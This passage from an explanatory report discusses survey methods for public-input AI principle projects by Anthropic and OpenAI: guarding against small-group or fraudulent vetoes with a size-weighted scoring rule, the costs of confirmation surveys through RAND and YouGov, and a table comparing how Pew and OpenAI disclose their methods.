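Reruns can also show whether one small group of participants is deciding the outcome. Researchers can leave out each opinion group in turn and see which principles change. If a group has a veto, they can change the scoring rule so that a group's influence depends on its size. One option is to raise each group's agreement to the power of its share of the participants before multiplying:

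score = (agreement in group A)^(A's share) × (agreement in group B)^(B's share) × …

The 60 fraudulent accounts that could block a principle with 95% support among sincere participants would lower its score from 0.90 to 0.11 under Anthropic's rule, but only from 0.95 to 0.84 under this one. A score of zero in any group would still block a principle, so the researchers would also need to set a minimum score, for example by adding one imaginary "agree" and one imaginary "disagree" vote to every group.

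The size-based rule also takes power from sincere minorities. A religious group with 6% of the participants would lose its veto along with the fraudsters, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them. A developer that wants to give small minorities strong protection has to pay for better recruitment or identity checks to make sure their members are real. Otherwise, it can use the size-based rule to rank principles and have staff investigate every case where a small group strongly objects.

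### Asking a new sample

People who had no part in producing the final wording should review it. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants, and says that doing so would require asking about both the proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour. The effects matter because people may like a rule in the abstract but dislike what it does. A confirmation survey could therefore show each principle with two replies, one from a model that follows it and one from a model that doesn't.

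Asking the original participants again would reveal misunderstandings but not selection bias. A new sample from the same supplier would also correct for chance in the first vote. Only a sample from a better source can show whether the panel's opinions differ from the public's.

For a list of 75 principles like Anthropic's, the developer could survey 2,000 adults from RAND's panel for ten minutes each for $62,000. If each person voted on half the list, about as many statements as Anthropic's participants saw, every principle would get about 1,000 votes. The margin of error would be three percentage points before weighting, compared with eight in the original survey. Also showing example replies would take longer and cost more.

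A cheaper plan is to confirm only the borderline principles. Eight of them would fit on RAND's shared survey for $16,000, but it runs only in April and October. YouGov charges $500 for every three statements on the same scale, and all 75 would cost $12,800 with 1,000 adults. The YouGov survey would help check whether chance or wording affected the original results, but its panel could share the original sample's biases.

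Companies as large as Anthropic and OpenAI can afford even the most expensive of these options. They may be more concerned about the delay and the risk that the public rejects a rule they have already decided to adopt.

### What developers should disclose

Publishing a survey's methods lets outsiders judge how large its errors might be, though it doesn't reduce them. Pew Research Center belongs to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative, whose members commit to publishing their methods. Pew describes the August 2026 panel survey in much more detail than OpenAI describes its 2025 study.

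| Information | Pew Research Center | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork company | SSRS | Not named |
| Recruitment method | Letters to random addresses since 2018, phone calls before | Not described |
| Fieldwork dates | 24–30 August 2026 | Not given |
| Languages | English and Spanish | Prompts in English, explanations in any language |
| Payment | $5 to $20 | Not given |
| Response rate | 3%, with a figure for each stage | Not given |
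| People removed for poor answers | 3 | Not given |
| Weights | Every trait, with the source of its population figures | None described |

Unlike many pollsters, OpenAI published its dataset and a frank list of limitations. Outsiders can use the data to look for careless rankings, but not to learn who declined to take part or who failed the unspecified entry requirements.

Anthropic's project has a similar gap, since Huang and colleagues don't report how many people failed the familiarity screen. Commercial researchers routinely publish such figures. AmeriSpeak, a probability panel run by the research organisation NORC, produced a transparency report for a survey of people with savings to invest. The report lists 17,987 people sampled and 4,027 completed interviews, and shows that 78.7% of people met the entry requirements, compared with the 80% the researchers had expected.

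A developer may worry that describing its fraud checks would help people evade them. It can keep the checks secret and still publish how many people it removed, broken down by age, education, language and country.
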